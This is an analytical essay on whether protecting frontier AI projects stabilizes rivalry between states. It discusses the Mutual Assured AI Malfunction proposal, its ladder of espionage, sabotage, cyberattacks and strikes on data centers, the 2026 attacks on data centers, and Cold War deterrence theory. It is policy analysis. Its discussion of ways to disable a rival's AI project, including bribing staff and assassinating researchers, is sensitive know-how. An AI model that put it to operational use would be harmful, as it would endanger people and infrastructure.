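# Whether hardening AI projects stabilizes or destabilizes deterrence between rivals

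## Deterrence, hardening and AI projects as targets

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from doing something by convincing it that the act would hurt it too much or would probably fail. Strategists worked out most of the theory for nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and since about 2025 some writers have applied it to advanced AI. They reason that a state whose rival came close to building superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) might threaten to sabotage or attack the rival's project rather than let it finish. The owner can respond by hardening the project, which means making it harder to disable by burying it, armoring it, surrounding it with air defenses, strengthening its cyber defenses or guarding against insiders.

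Hardening could make such a standoff safer or more dangerous. Suppose a state starts moving its largest training cluster, the linked chips on which it builds its most capable models, under a mountain. Its rival has some reason to relax, because a government that no longer fears losing its project overnight has less reason to act in haste. Protected missiles had roughly that effect in nuclear strategy. But the rival also has reason to attack soon, because it may have no way to stop the project once the cluster is inside the mountain.

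In September 2026, Reuters reported that the United Arab Emirates was reworking a 5-gigawatt AI data center project because of the Iran war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). In *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, Stan (2026) wrote that the new plan replaces a single ten-square-mile campus with a scattered network of smaller, hardened sites. Officials were also considering putting the most sensitive facilities, such as military data centers, inside mountains, according to a Chinese account of the same plans (凤凰网, *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图*, 2026). Because the Emirates were protecting computers from Iranian drones and missiles, rather than shielding a bid for superintelligence from a rival determined to prevent it, the case is better evidence that owners will consider burying data centers than of how a frightened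 rival would react.

### Punishment, denial and two kinds of first strike

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening to hurt the actor afterwards. For example, American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*). Such a threat works, if at all, by making the attacker expect to regret the attack, since it does nothing to block the attack itself.

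Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. The Emirati plans include drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. If Iranian planners conclude that most of what they launch will miss or do little damage, they may decide not to attack, even if nobody threatens to retaliate.

A second distinction is between two reasons for striking first. A state strikes preemptively when it believes the other side is about to attack. The usual textbook example is Israel's raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, although historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack. A preventive strike aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In the 1960s American officials weighed plans against China's young nuclear program, one of the precedents that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss in *Superintelligence Strategy*.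 The officials were worried about what China could do once it had a bomb, rather than about an imminent attack.

Writers on AI use "prevention" and "preemption" loosely. Hendrycks and his co-authors write of "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja call the same thing preemption. By the definitions above, such sabotage is nearly always preventive, because a half-trained model is not an imminent attack. Hendrycks and Khoja use the stronger word because they expect powerful states to see a rival with sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. Governments also find preemption much easier to justify, so calling sabotage preemptive can make it seem more legitimate.

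### What there is to attack

A frontier AI project, one working at the limit of current capability, needs skilled staff and many thousands of specialized chips, along with electricity, cooling and buildings for the chips. It produces model weights, the very large set of numbers, learned in training, that determines how the model behaves.

Data centers are the easiest part of an AI project to find. In *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), Connor Martin attributes their vulnerability to their size, fixed location and interdependent systems. They have historically averaged around 100,000 square feet, and those that train frontier models can be far larger. Most are above ground, and their owners cannot move them in a crisis the way the United States moved its B-1 bombers out of Britain that October.

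On March 1, 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that the Uptime Institute judged this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that rent out computing on the largest scale. An attacker can stop chips from working without hitting them. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power delivery, and in some places water from the fire suppression systems did further harm, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026).

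Disruption was nevertheless local and limited. Amazon spreads its services over separate sites, so others can take over when one fails. A large training run has less of this redundancy because it ties many chips together on one job. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, describes today's computing as very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. This may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites better algorithms, better hardware and progress in training across many sites, and predicts that very large data centers will eventually be unnecessary for advancing frontier AI.

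The harm a strike does depends on what the victim can replace. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones took out three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex. Its supercomputers there run on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily buy again because of export restrictions. Data, by contrast, can be recovered if copies survive. By September Amazon had concluded that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of its damaged facilities, but most customers had recovered by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Model weights are also data, so a project with good copies elsewhere could lose its cluster and a great deal of time but keep its latest model. However, keeping more copies gives thieves more places to look.

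A rival can also recruit, bribe or coerce a project's staff, and Delaney includes assassinations of leading researchers among the measures a desperate state might consider. The most advanced chips reach a project through fragile supply chains, which Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could cut off for months or even years. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) adds that a hostile state could stir up existing local resentment of data centers and of the power and water projects that serve them.

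### Physical, cyber and personnel hardening

Physical hardening protects buildings and equipment against force. It includes burial, blast-resistant concrete, air defense, and backup power and cooling. It also includes dispersal, which means an attacker has to destroy several sites instead of one. Ordinary security at a commercial data center provides little of this protection. Chan notes that Amazon's guards, fences, cameras and alarms exist to keep out intruders, not to defend against missiles.

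With the country at war, Russia's Digital Development Ministry approved recommendations in October 2026 for protecting data centers from drones, which include placing strategically important ones underground or in bunkers, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). A week later, Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026) reported that Rostelecom, the country's largest internet provider, planned underground data centers and was discussing one with the mining company Nornickel. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier training clusters are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and that fixing all of a project's weaknesses would take time and effort that its owner would rather spend on staying ahead.

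Cyber hardening keeps intruders out of the networks, the training process, the weights and the control systems for power and cooling. Personnel hardening guards against insiders, for instance by vetting staff and limiting what any one person can see or change. Neither shows up on a satellite image. A project could also be strong in one kind of hardening and weak in the others, and burying a cluster under 80 meters of rock does not make it much safer if one of its administrators has been bribed.

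All three are meant to raise survivability, the chance that the project still works after an attack. They also have ordinary uses, since a company wants to keep criminals and terrorists away from its models whatever it thinks about great-power politics. Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that for threats of sabotage to restrain rivals, security must be strong enough to stop non-state groups from stealing the models but weak enough that states can still see each other's progress and interfere with it. That balance seems hard to achieve deliberately, because skilled criminals and mediocre intelligence services have similar abilities, and the defenses that stop one will often stop the other.

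### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for holding rivals in check with threats of sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states expect rivals to disable any bid for AI dominance. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in March 2025. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

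According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, or everyone's security if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have reason to fear both outcomes.

The first branch holds only if the lead is large and durable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such a lead could come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody could close it, and whoever held it might develop weapons that cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. They write that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances that the United States would use such a system only for peaceful purposes.

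There are reasons to doubt that branch. Delaney notes that disabling every one of a rival's nuclear weapons would be very difficult, possibly even for an early superintelligence, and that dozens of warheads might survive. If takeoff is slow, or the laggard can keep stealing the leader's models, there may be no decisive lead to fear. These objections don't apply to the second branch, which requires neither hostile intent nor a lasting lead, though it does require the rival's government to believe that losing control is a real possibility.

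Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, a ranking of hostile acts by severity:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival project is doing and how far along it is.
2. Covert sabotage, by insiders or hackers, which the victim may not recognize as an attack.
3. Overt cyberattacks that visibly disrupt the project or the infrastructure it depends on.
4. Kinetic attacks, meaning physical strikes, on data centers.
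5. Broader hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja treat kinetic attack as a last resort. A state that starts with a small disruption does some damage, shows its rival where the limits lie, and leaves time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja name the intelligence recursion as the activity most worth deterring, though they doubt that deterrence needs an exact red line.

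*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the major AI powers are already in the standoff it calls MAIM, by default, because sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy. Delaney separates this forecast from the paper's recommendation that states try to make the standoff stable. He breaks the forecast into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the challenger. First, China would have to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence (about 70%). Given that, China would have to attack and delay American development by at least six months (60%). The United States would then have to back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one analyst's guesses, but they illustrate how a forecast can be unlikely even when each step is likely.

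*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that MAIM describes the strategic situation correctly but doubts that the regime, as proposed, would be effective or stable. The attacks of 2026 leave little doubt that states can and will hit data centers, but they do not settle the matter, because Iran and Ukraine did so in wars already under way. Ukraine was also retaliating for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, and Russia was years behind the AI frontier.

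MAIM does not threaten retaliation, so its likeness to MAD is misleading on this point. Under MAD a state hits back after it is attacked, whereas under MAIM it disables a rival's project in advance, when it judges the project to be an imminent danger, even if nobody has attacked anybody. Hendrycks and Khoja state that "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation", or even on the victim finding out who was responsible. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed presenting the paper, is less careful. It describes preemptive sabotage in one paragraph and says in the next that destabilizing projects "will provoke retaliation". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) does propose a retaliatory threat, recommending that the United States commit itself to sanctions and other responses if a foreign state steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. This is deterrence by punishment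 and protects AI projects, whereas MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial and targets them.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, have turned this into an objection. They argue that a state loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it may as well defy it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that keeps racing, because hardening against sabotage would leave that state with fewer resources for research.

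That answer assumes the hardening is slow and expensive. If it were quick, or if the owner accepted the expense, the rival would lose the ability its threat depends on. A nuclear power can still threaten a rival that has put its missiles out of reach of a first strike, because it has missiles of its own, but a state relying on MAIM can make its threat only while the other side's project is vulnerable. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and why *Superintelligence Strategy* draws a parallel with the old limits on missile defense.

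## Why survivable nuclear forces make a first strike less attractive

Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that an aggressor has to fear only the weapons its victim still has after the attack, and that there may be very few of them. Most Western writers on nuclear war in the late 1950s assumed that the balance between the superpowers was largely self-sustaining, because both sides had hydrogen bombs and neither could attack without being destroyed in return. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten obsolete American bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, put the chance of any one of those bombers surviving at about one in a million, even if each had its own base and a shelter that could withstand anything outside the bomb's crater.

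He therefore distinguished the ability to strike first from the ability to strike back after an attack, and argued that only the ability to strike back deters. A retaliatory force has to be affordable and safe to run for years in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past its defenses, and destroy targets that may also be sheltered. Putting concrete around a missile helps only with surviving the attack. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, accordingly asked whether even large numbers of hardened missiles would by themselves make deterrence stable.

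Wohlstetter most wanted to avoid a situation in which each side could destroy the other's forces by striking first. He compared it to a gun duel in a Western, where waiting is reckless even for a man who would rather not shoot. Under first-strike stability, by contrast, neither side expects to do better by striking first, even in a crisis when it thinks war is likely.

### How the fear of attack feeds on itself

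In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects this, and so on without end.

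Suppose neither government wants war, but a first strike would destroy most of either side's missiles. Government A might ready its missiles for quick launch, since slow ones may never leave the ground. Officials in B then see that this force could disarm them within minutes, and they cannot tell whether its crews mean to retaliate or to attack. So B readies its missiles too, and A, which had been unsure about B, now has evidence of preparations. Each step is a reasonable precaution that makes the next one look more urgent.

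Schelling then assigned a value to each outcome. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and a war in which both strike at once is worth 0. A side that achieves surprise gets *h*, and its victim gets −*h*. Each side also has some probability *P* of attacking irrationally or by mistake. A side that waits has an expected payoff of (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, while one that strikes has an expected payoff of (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is better as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*.

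If *h* is 0.5, peace holds until one side thinks the chance of an unreasoned attack is above 50%. If *h* is 0.9, a chance just over 10% is enough to make both sides attack. Protecting missiles lowers *h* because a surprise attack then achieves less. A government can therefore be much more suspicious of its rival before striking becomes its best move.

Schelling also found, unexpectedly, that if both players are fully rational and know each other's *P*, fear doesn't build up by degrees. The original risk either justifies an attack or it doesn't, and thinking about what the other side thinks adds nothing. He restored the spiral by giving each side an imperfect warning system, which can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one. Reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid will demand less evidence before it launches, which makes it more likely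 to launch by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. Schelling calculated that if the two sides were otherwise alike, they could be better off with no warning systems.

Survivable forces break this loop because they give a government time. If it will still be able to retaliate tomorrow, it can wait to check whether a warning is a false alarm. Its rival then faces a smaller risk of a mistaken attack. Schelling concluded that a state may therefore want its enemy's weapons to be safe from attack. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their joint vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

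Wohlstetter warned that dispersal, mobility and constant alert make forces harder to destroy but raise the risk of accidents. The Air Force partly addressed this risk with a "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers took off on a serious warning but turned back unless they received a further order to attack. A missile cannot turn back, so there is a strong case for protecting it well enough that nobody has to launch it in a hurry.

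### A missile exchange in numbers

Suppose two states each have 100 single-warhead missiles, and 30 missiles are enough to do unacceptable damage to either state. If the missiles stand in the open, an incoming warhead destroys its target with probability 0.9. A strike with all 100 leaves the victim with about 10, too few to do unacceptable damage in return. The attacker doesn't even need to fire them all. After 78 shots, the victim has just under 30 missiles left on average, and the attacker still has 22 to threaten the victim's cities. Both governments can work this out, so each has a reason to fire first, as in Wohlstetter's gun duel.

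If the missiles are in hardened silos and a warhead's chance of destroying one falls to 0.3, a full strike leaves about 70 missiles. That is more than twice what the victim needs to retaliate, and the attacker has no warheads left. Getting the survivors below 30 would take about 340 warheads, and the attacker has only 100. Neither side can gain by striking first, and each knows that the other can't either.

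The example depends on each missile carrying one warhead. If each carried ten, 35 missiles could deliver the 340 warheads, and the victim would lose ten warheads instead of one with each silo destroyed. Hardening may then not offset the advantage of shooting first.

The number of missiles also affects stability. In Schelling's example, each shot has an even chance of destroying a missile, and the defender needs 100 missiles to survive. An attacker must therefore fire just over 200 missiles at a force of 200, more than 800 at a force of 400, and more than 2,400 at a force of 800. A treaty that allows both sides many missiles can therefore be more stable than one that allows them few, because a side that cheated would have to hide far more missiles to gain a decisive advantage. Schelling called the example greatly simplified and too specialized to make much of a case for arms races, but it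 does show that cutting weapons and preventing war are separate aims.

Average outcomes make a first strike look more reliable than it would be. Leitenberg (2026), in a study of American plans to destroy enemy nuclear forces, lists unreliable missiles, biased aim and "fratricide" among the obstacles. Fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion wrecks the next to arrive, is a particular problem for an attacker that fires several warheads at each silo. If the warheads shared the same bias in aim, most of them could miss. The victim might also launch its missiles before the attacking warheads arrived. A planner would have to trust many untested estimates at once, with no second attempt. Even so, Wohlstetter cautioned defenders against taking comfort in not knowing how accurate an attacker's missiles are, since an attacker that does know will not be deterred by the defenders' ignorance.

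### Protecting weapons and protecting cities

The classical argument for protecting weapons does not extend to protecting people. Schelling wrote that plans to prevent surprise attack aim at "the safety of weapons rather than the safety of people". He called a weapon that can hurt only people, and cannot damage the other side's striking force, "profoundly defensive", because its owner gains nothing by using it first. He compared the arrangement to the old practice of exchanging hostages. Each side's population guarantees its government's good behavior, but only while that population remains vulnerable.

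The U.S. Navy was urgently looking for ways to detect Soviet submarines. Schelling agreed that it had to, but he hoped it would fail, because missile submarines that nobody could find would give both countries a force they did not have to launch quickly for fear of losing it.

Missile defenses over cities can cancel the stability that hardened silos provide. In the earlier example with hardened missiles, suppose one side builds a defense that stops 60% of incoming missiles. If its rival fires all 100 missiles, 40 get through, so the defense offers little protection against a full attack. But if the side with the defense strikes first, the rival has about 70 missiles left and only 28 get through, fewer than the 30 needed to deter. A mediocre defense is much more useful against a force weakened by a first strike than against a full one. Even if the side building the defense doesn't intend to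 attack, its rival has to consider the possibility. The rival can respond by building more missiles, preparing to launch on warning, or, in the worst case, attacking before the defense works.

Shelters also increase the number of weapons an attacker needs. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. It would take about 60 if the city had good blast shelters, and perhaps more than a thousand if the shelters were deep in rock.

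He didn't conclude that governments should leave their cities undefended. War might start by accident despite deterrence, and defenses could raise the number of Americans who survived a badly organized attack from 50 million to 120 million. Opposing city defenses therefore meant accepting a worse war in order to make war less likely, and people who doubted that deterrence would hold forever had good reason to refuse that trade.

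### Missile defense and the ABM Treaty

This became a practical question in the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union began to deploy anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) around Moscow. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Johnson in a draft memorandum, *Production and Deployment of the Nike-X*, that the Soviet deployment and other events were forcing a decision on the long-running question of whether to deploy an American system.

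In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech in San Francisco, McNamara (1967) based American policy on "assured destruction", the ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after a surprise attack. By his figures, 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, and American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. He expected the Soviets to protect their own deterrent just as carefully. He predicted that they would respond to a heavy American missile defense by adding enough offensive weapons to cancel it (passage reproduced in U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He also announced a light system in the speech, meant mainly for the few missiles that China might have in the 1970s.

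Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin found this reasoning repellent. He had discussed it that February with the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, who wanted both superpowers to stop. According to an American official's notes in the U.S. State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Kosygin asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He accepted most of McNamara's premises, including that defenses cost more than missiles and encourage the other side to build more missiles. But he thought that nuclear war would become pointless if every country could perfect its defenses, and that any money saved on defenses would go into offensive weapons.

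At the Glassboro summit in June, Johnson repeatedly asked Kosygin for a time and place to begin talks. Read's summary, *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*, records that Kosygin called offensive weapons the greater cause of tension and wanted to deal with Vietnam and the Middle East first. Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* credits McNamara with arguing at the summit that a missile shield might provoke a first strike on the country building it. Read's summary does not mention McNamara's argument, so it may have been added to later accounts, though people were certainly making that argument at the time.

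Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty with the United States that was built on the reasoning Kosygin had called misanthropic. The preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, states that limiting defenses would help curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war. Each side could defend its capital and one field of intercontinental missiles, at least 1,300 kilometers apart. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that these limits prevented either side from building a nationwide defense, so the other's retaliatory missiles could still get through. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one area each. Letting each side defend a missile field follows directly from the distinction between weapons and cities. The distinction fits the defense of a capital less well, although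 a capital also contains the people who would order retaliation.

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, arguing that it needed defenses against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. The treaty ended on June 13, 2002, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*.

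The treaty's record is mixed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits it with contributing to strategic stability and making deep cuts in both arsenals possible. But both sides added thousands of warheads in the decade after they signed it, mostly by putting several on each missile, and the deep cuts came only at the end of the Cold War. The number of deployed warheads kept falling for years after the American withdrawal, though in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a set of new Russian delivery systems as an answer to American missile defense. The United States had by then built only a few dozen long-range interceptors, far too few to stop a Russian attack, so nobody has yet seen how a rival would respond to a much larger defense.

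### Shelters and leadership bunkers

Civil defense raised the same problem in a less technical form. The United States promoted fallout shelters in the early 1960s, then largely lost interest. The Soviet Union persisted, building blast shelters in its cities, planning to evacuate most of the people who would not fit in them, and digging deep command bunkers for its leaders.

In the 1970s, American critics of détente saw Soviet civil defense as preparation to fight a nuclear war and still function afterward. The historian Richard Pipes, who had led an outside review of the CIA's estimates of Soviet strategy in 1976, argued this in his 1977 essay *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War*. He treated civil defense as one part of a doctrine that also included striking first and targeting the enemy's weapons.

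The CIA was less alarmed. In 1978 it estimated that the Soviets had blast shelters for about 110,000 leaders and officials but for only about 10 to 20% of people in cities, and it did not believe that this would embolden the leadership to run a higher risk of nuclear attack. By that estimate, at least 80% of city dwellers were still hostages to retaliation. Pipes could reply that the number of people sheltered mattered less than Moscow's choice to protect its leaders.

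Leadership bunkers are hard to classify under the distinction between protecting weapons and protecting cities. Leaders who expect to survive a war may be more willing to start one. But a bunker also protects someone who can order retaliation, and Wohlstetter listed the ability to make and communicate that decision among the things a deterrent needs. Each government seems to have considered its own bunkers a sensible precaution and its rival's a threat. Americans generally regarded their own underground command centers, at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania and Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, as part of deterrence. Yet in 1980 President Carter signed a directive, PD-59, that gave more weight to Soviet leaders and their command posts as targets.

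### Objections to the classical argument

Silos become more vulnerable as the missiles aimed at them improve. An article in Scientific American (1983) estimated that a half-megaton warhead had to explode within about 300 meters of an American Minuteman silo to destroy it. Such accuracy is decisive against a silo but hardly matters against a city. By then, some American strategists had warned of a "window of vulnerability" that would open in the early 1980s, when they expected Soviet missiles to be able to destroy American silos, and close when new American missiles arrived a few years later. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) disputes that the danger was real. The fear still encouraged the United States to seek missiles that could survive an attack and then destroy Soviet silos, and the resulting weapon made Soviet forces less survivable.

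Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that the problem has since become much worse. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), they put the chance that one warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and about 90% today. In the example above, 91 of the 100 missiles would survive a full strike at the older figure and 10 at the newer one, which is no better than leaving them in the open. Part of the improvement comes from a new fuze, described in Kristensen's *Warhead “Super-Fuze” Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force*, that the Navy added to one of its submarine warheads during a routine life extension. The fuze adjusts the height of the explosion so that a warhead on course to overshoot can still go off close enough to destroy the silo.

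Nuclear forces are also getting harder to hide. The American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, but radar satellites, drones and ground sensors now make such searches easier. Submarines have not always been safe either. At times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Lieber and Press conclude that further cuts in nuclear arsenals could be dangerous because they leave an attacker fewer targets to destroy, which is consistent with Schelling's arithmetic.

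This objection challenges confidence that forces would survive more than it challenges the value of survivability. Lieber and Press accept the older view that neither superpower could have disarmed the other in the later decades of the Cold War. They also think states can still protect a deterrent, though weaker states will struggle. Their 90% figure is for one warhead against one silo at a known location. A disarming strike has to deal with almost the entire arsenal at once, including mobile missiles and missiles that the victim may launch on warning. But if governments respond to better accuracy by relying on quick launch, they bring back the nervousness that silos were supposed to relieve.

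Other strategists rejected the distinction between weapons and cities. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, who coined the mocking acronym MAD for mutual assured destruction, thought it perverse for a government to keep its own citizens exposed on purpose, and he argued that defenses could replace part of the threat. Supporters of President Reagan's missile defense program later added that even an imperfect defense strengthens deterrence, because an attacker can't know which of its warheads will arrive. This is a good argument for defending missile fields, since an attacker who needs to destroy nearly all the missiles can't risk losing warheads at random. It is weaker for cities, where a few warheads are enough and the defense works best after its owner has struck first. Wohlstetter granted that a leakproof defense would make deterring an attack unimportant, but he thought such a defense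 was becoming steadily less likely.

A last objection is that stability between the superpowers might make smaller wars safer to start. The United States had threatened to answer a Soviet attack on its allies with nuclear weapons, and that threat becomes hard to believe if Soviet forces would survive to destroy American cities. Schelling took this objection seriously, but replied that a limited nuclear reprisal would become more credible once neither side feared it was the start of an all-out attack. He did not claim that such an exchange would certainly stay limited.

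## Whether a protected AI project is more like a retaliatory force or a missile shield

Classical deterrence theory holds that hardened missile silos are stabilizing and that missile shields over cities are destabilizing. An AI project resembles a missile in a silo in that an enemy may want to destroy it early. But a training cluster cannot be used to retaliate. A rival fears the system the cluster might produce, which could do more than any shield to strip other states of their deterrents.

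Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare fortifying an AI project to building missile defenses, so they treat it as something states should limit. RAND's Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers to compare it to protecting retaliatory forces. He objects that MAIM works only if both sides can carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAD kept the peace because neither side could.

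### The argument that hardening is destabilizing

The argument has four premises:

1. A lead in AI could become decisive, allowing whoever holds it to dominate or disarm everyone else.
2. A trailing state's main protection is its ability to disable the leader's project before that happens.
3. Hardening the project removes this ability.
4. The trailing state will not accept the loss.

If all four hold, hardening pushes the trailing state toward attacking early or threatening something worse than sabotage. This can happen even if the project's owner has no hostile plans and only wanted to keep out spies.

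Deterrence here depends largely on what the trailing state's leaders believe. Karl Mueller of RAND stresses this in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. Even if AGI could never make a disarming strike possible, a government might still attack if it thought its rival was about to gain that ability.

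### Whether a lead could be decisive

Hendrycks and Khoja think speed would matter more than any particular weapon. A state with vastly better AI could develop and field new weapons faster than its rivals could respond to the previous ones. They expect such a lead to come from an intelligence recursion. That possibility is less remote than when they published their essay in September 2025, because by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research.

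Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country will get far ahead. They note that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. The six-month gap is reassuring only if progress continues at roughly its present pace. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the present pace.

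Even a large lead in AI might not give a state a decisive military advantage. James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with superintelligence would find it extremely hard to escape nuclear retaliation, because its enemies have many cheap countermeasures. They can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks. A general can choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and an AI would lack the information to predict the result. If missile defense became nearly perfect, a nuclear state could smuggle small bombs into enemy cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike at full scale, so a leader who ordered one would be risking the country's survival on the accuracy of a simulation.

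Fearon uses North Korea to show how little other advantages matter against a nuclear-armed state. It has about 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, an AI-driven economic boom would not enable the United States to conquer China. Fearon also complains that if debaters may assume AI can do anything physics allows, they can always invent a threat that nothing can counter. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all AI research everywhere, including one's own.

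Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, expects AI to help states find their enemies' nuclear forces and hide their own. Better sensors and analysis might expose missile submarines. But large numbers of underwater drones could imitate a submarine's signature, and AI could insert fake images into an enemy's satellite feed. He thinks any advantage in finding or hiding forces may be brief and hard to measure.

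Intelligence may also be slow to turn into power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with years between a scientific discovery and a manufactured product. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a competitive cost, which could sometimes be unworkable.

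These are good reasons to doubt that an AI lead would soon cancel nuclear deterrence. They are weaker evidence that a frightened government would agree, and they don't address loss of control, on which Fearon says he has no considered view. Mazarr reports that so far neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect a sudden, decisive shift. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. Delaney puts the chance that China would fear disempowerment at 70% because he expects Chinese officials to become much more aware of AI's implications as its effects become visible. He notes, though, that influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

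### What hardening would take from a rival

A trailing state has ways to protect itself other than sabotage. It may have nuclear weapons, and it can try to catch up, steal the leader's models or negotiate. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power's weapons are its main protection, and moving a rival's cluster under a mountain does not weaken them. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. They would then want to spy on American projects but have little reason to damage them. According to a July 2026 RAND analysis, countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they were more resilient.

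Russia has fewer alternatives than China, and Delaney thinks it may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The premise that sabotage is a trailing state's main protection therefore describes Russia better than China, although most of the literature is about China.

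Critics also doubt that sabotage protects anyone much. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it.

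The critics direct this objection at MAIM, but it also weakens the case against hardening. If sabotage can only delay a project, a rival loses less when hardening prevents it. It is hard to argue both that MAIM's threats are weak and that removing them would be disastrous, unless the rival's leaders overestimate what sabotage can do.

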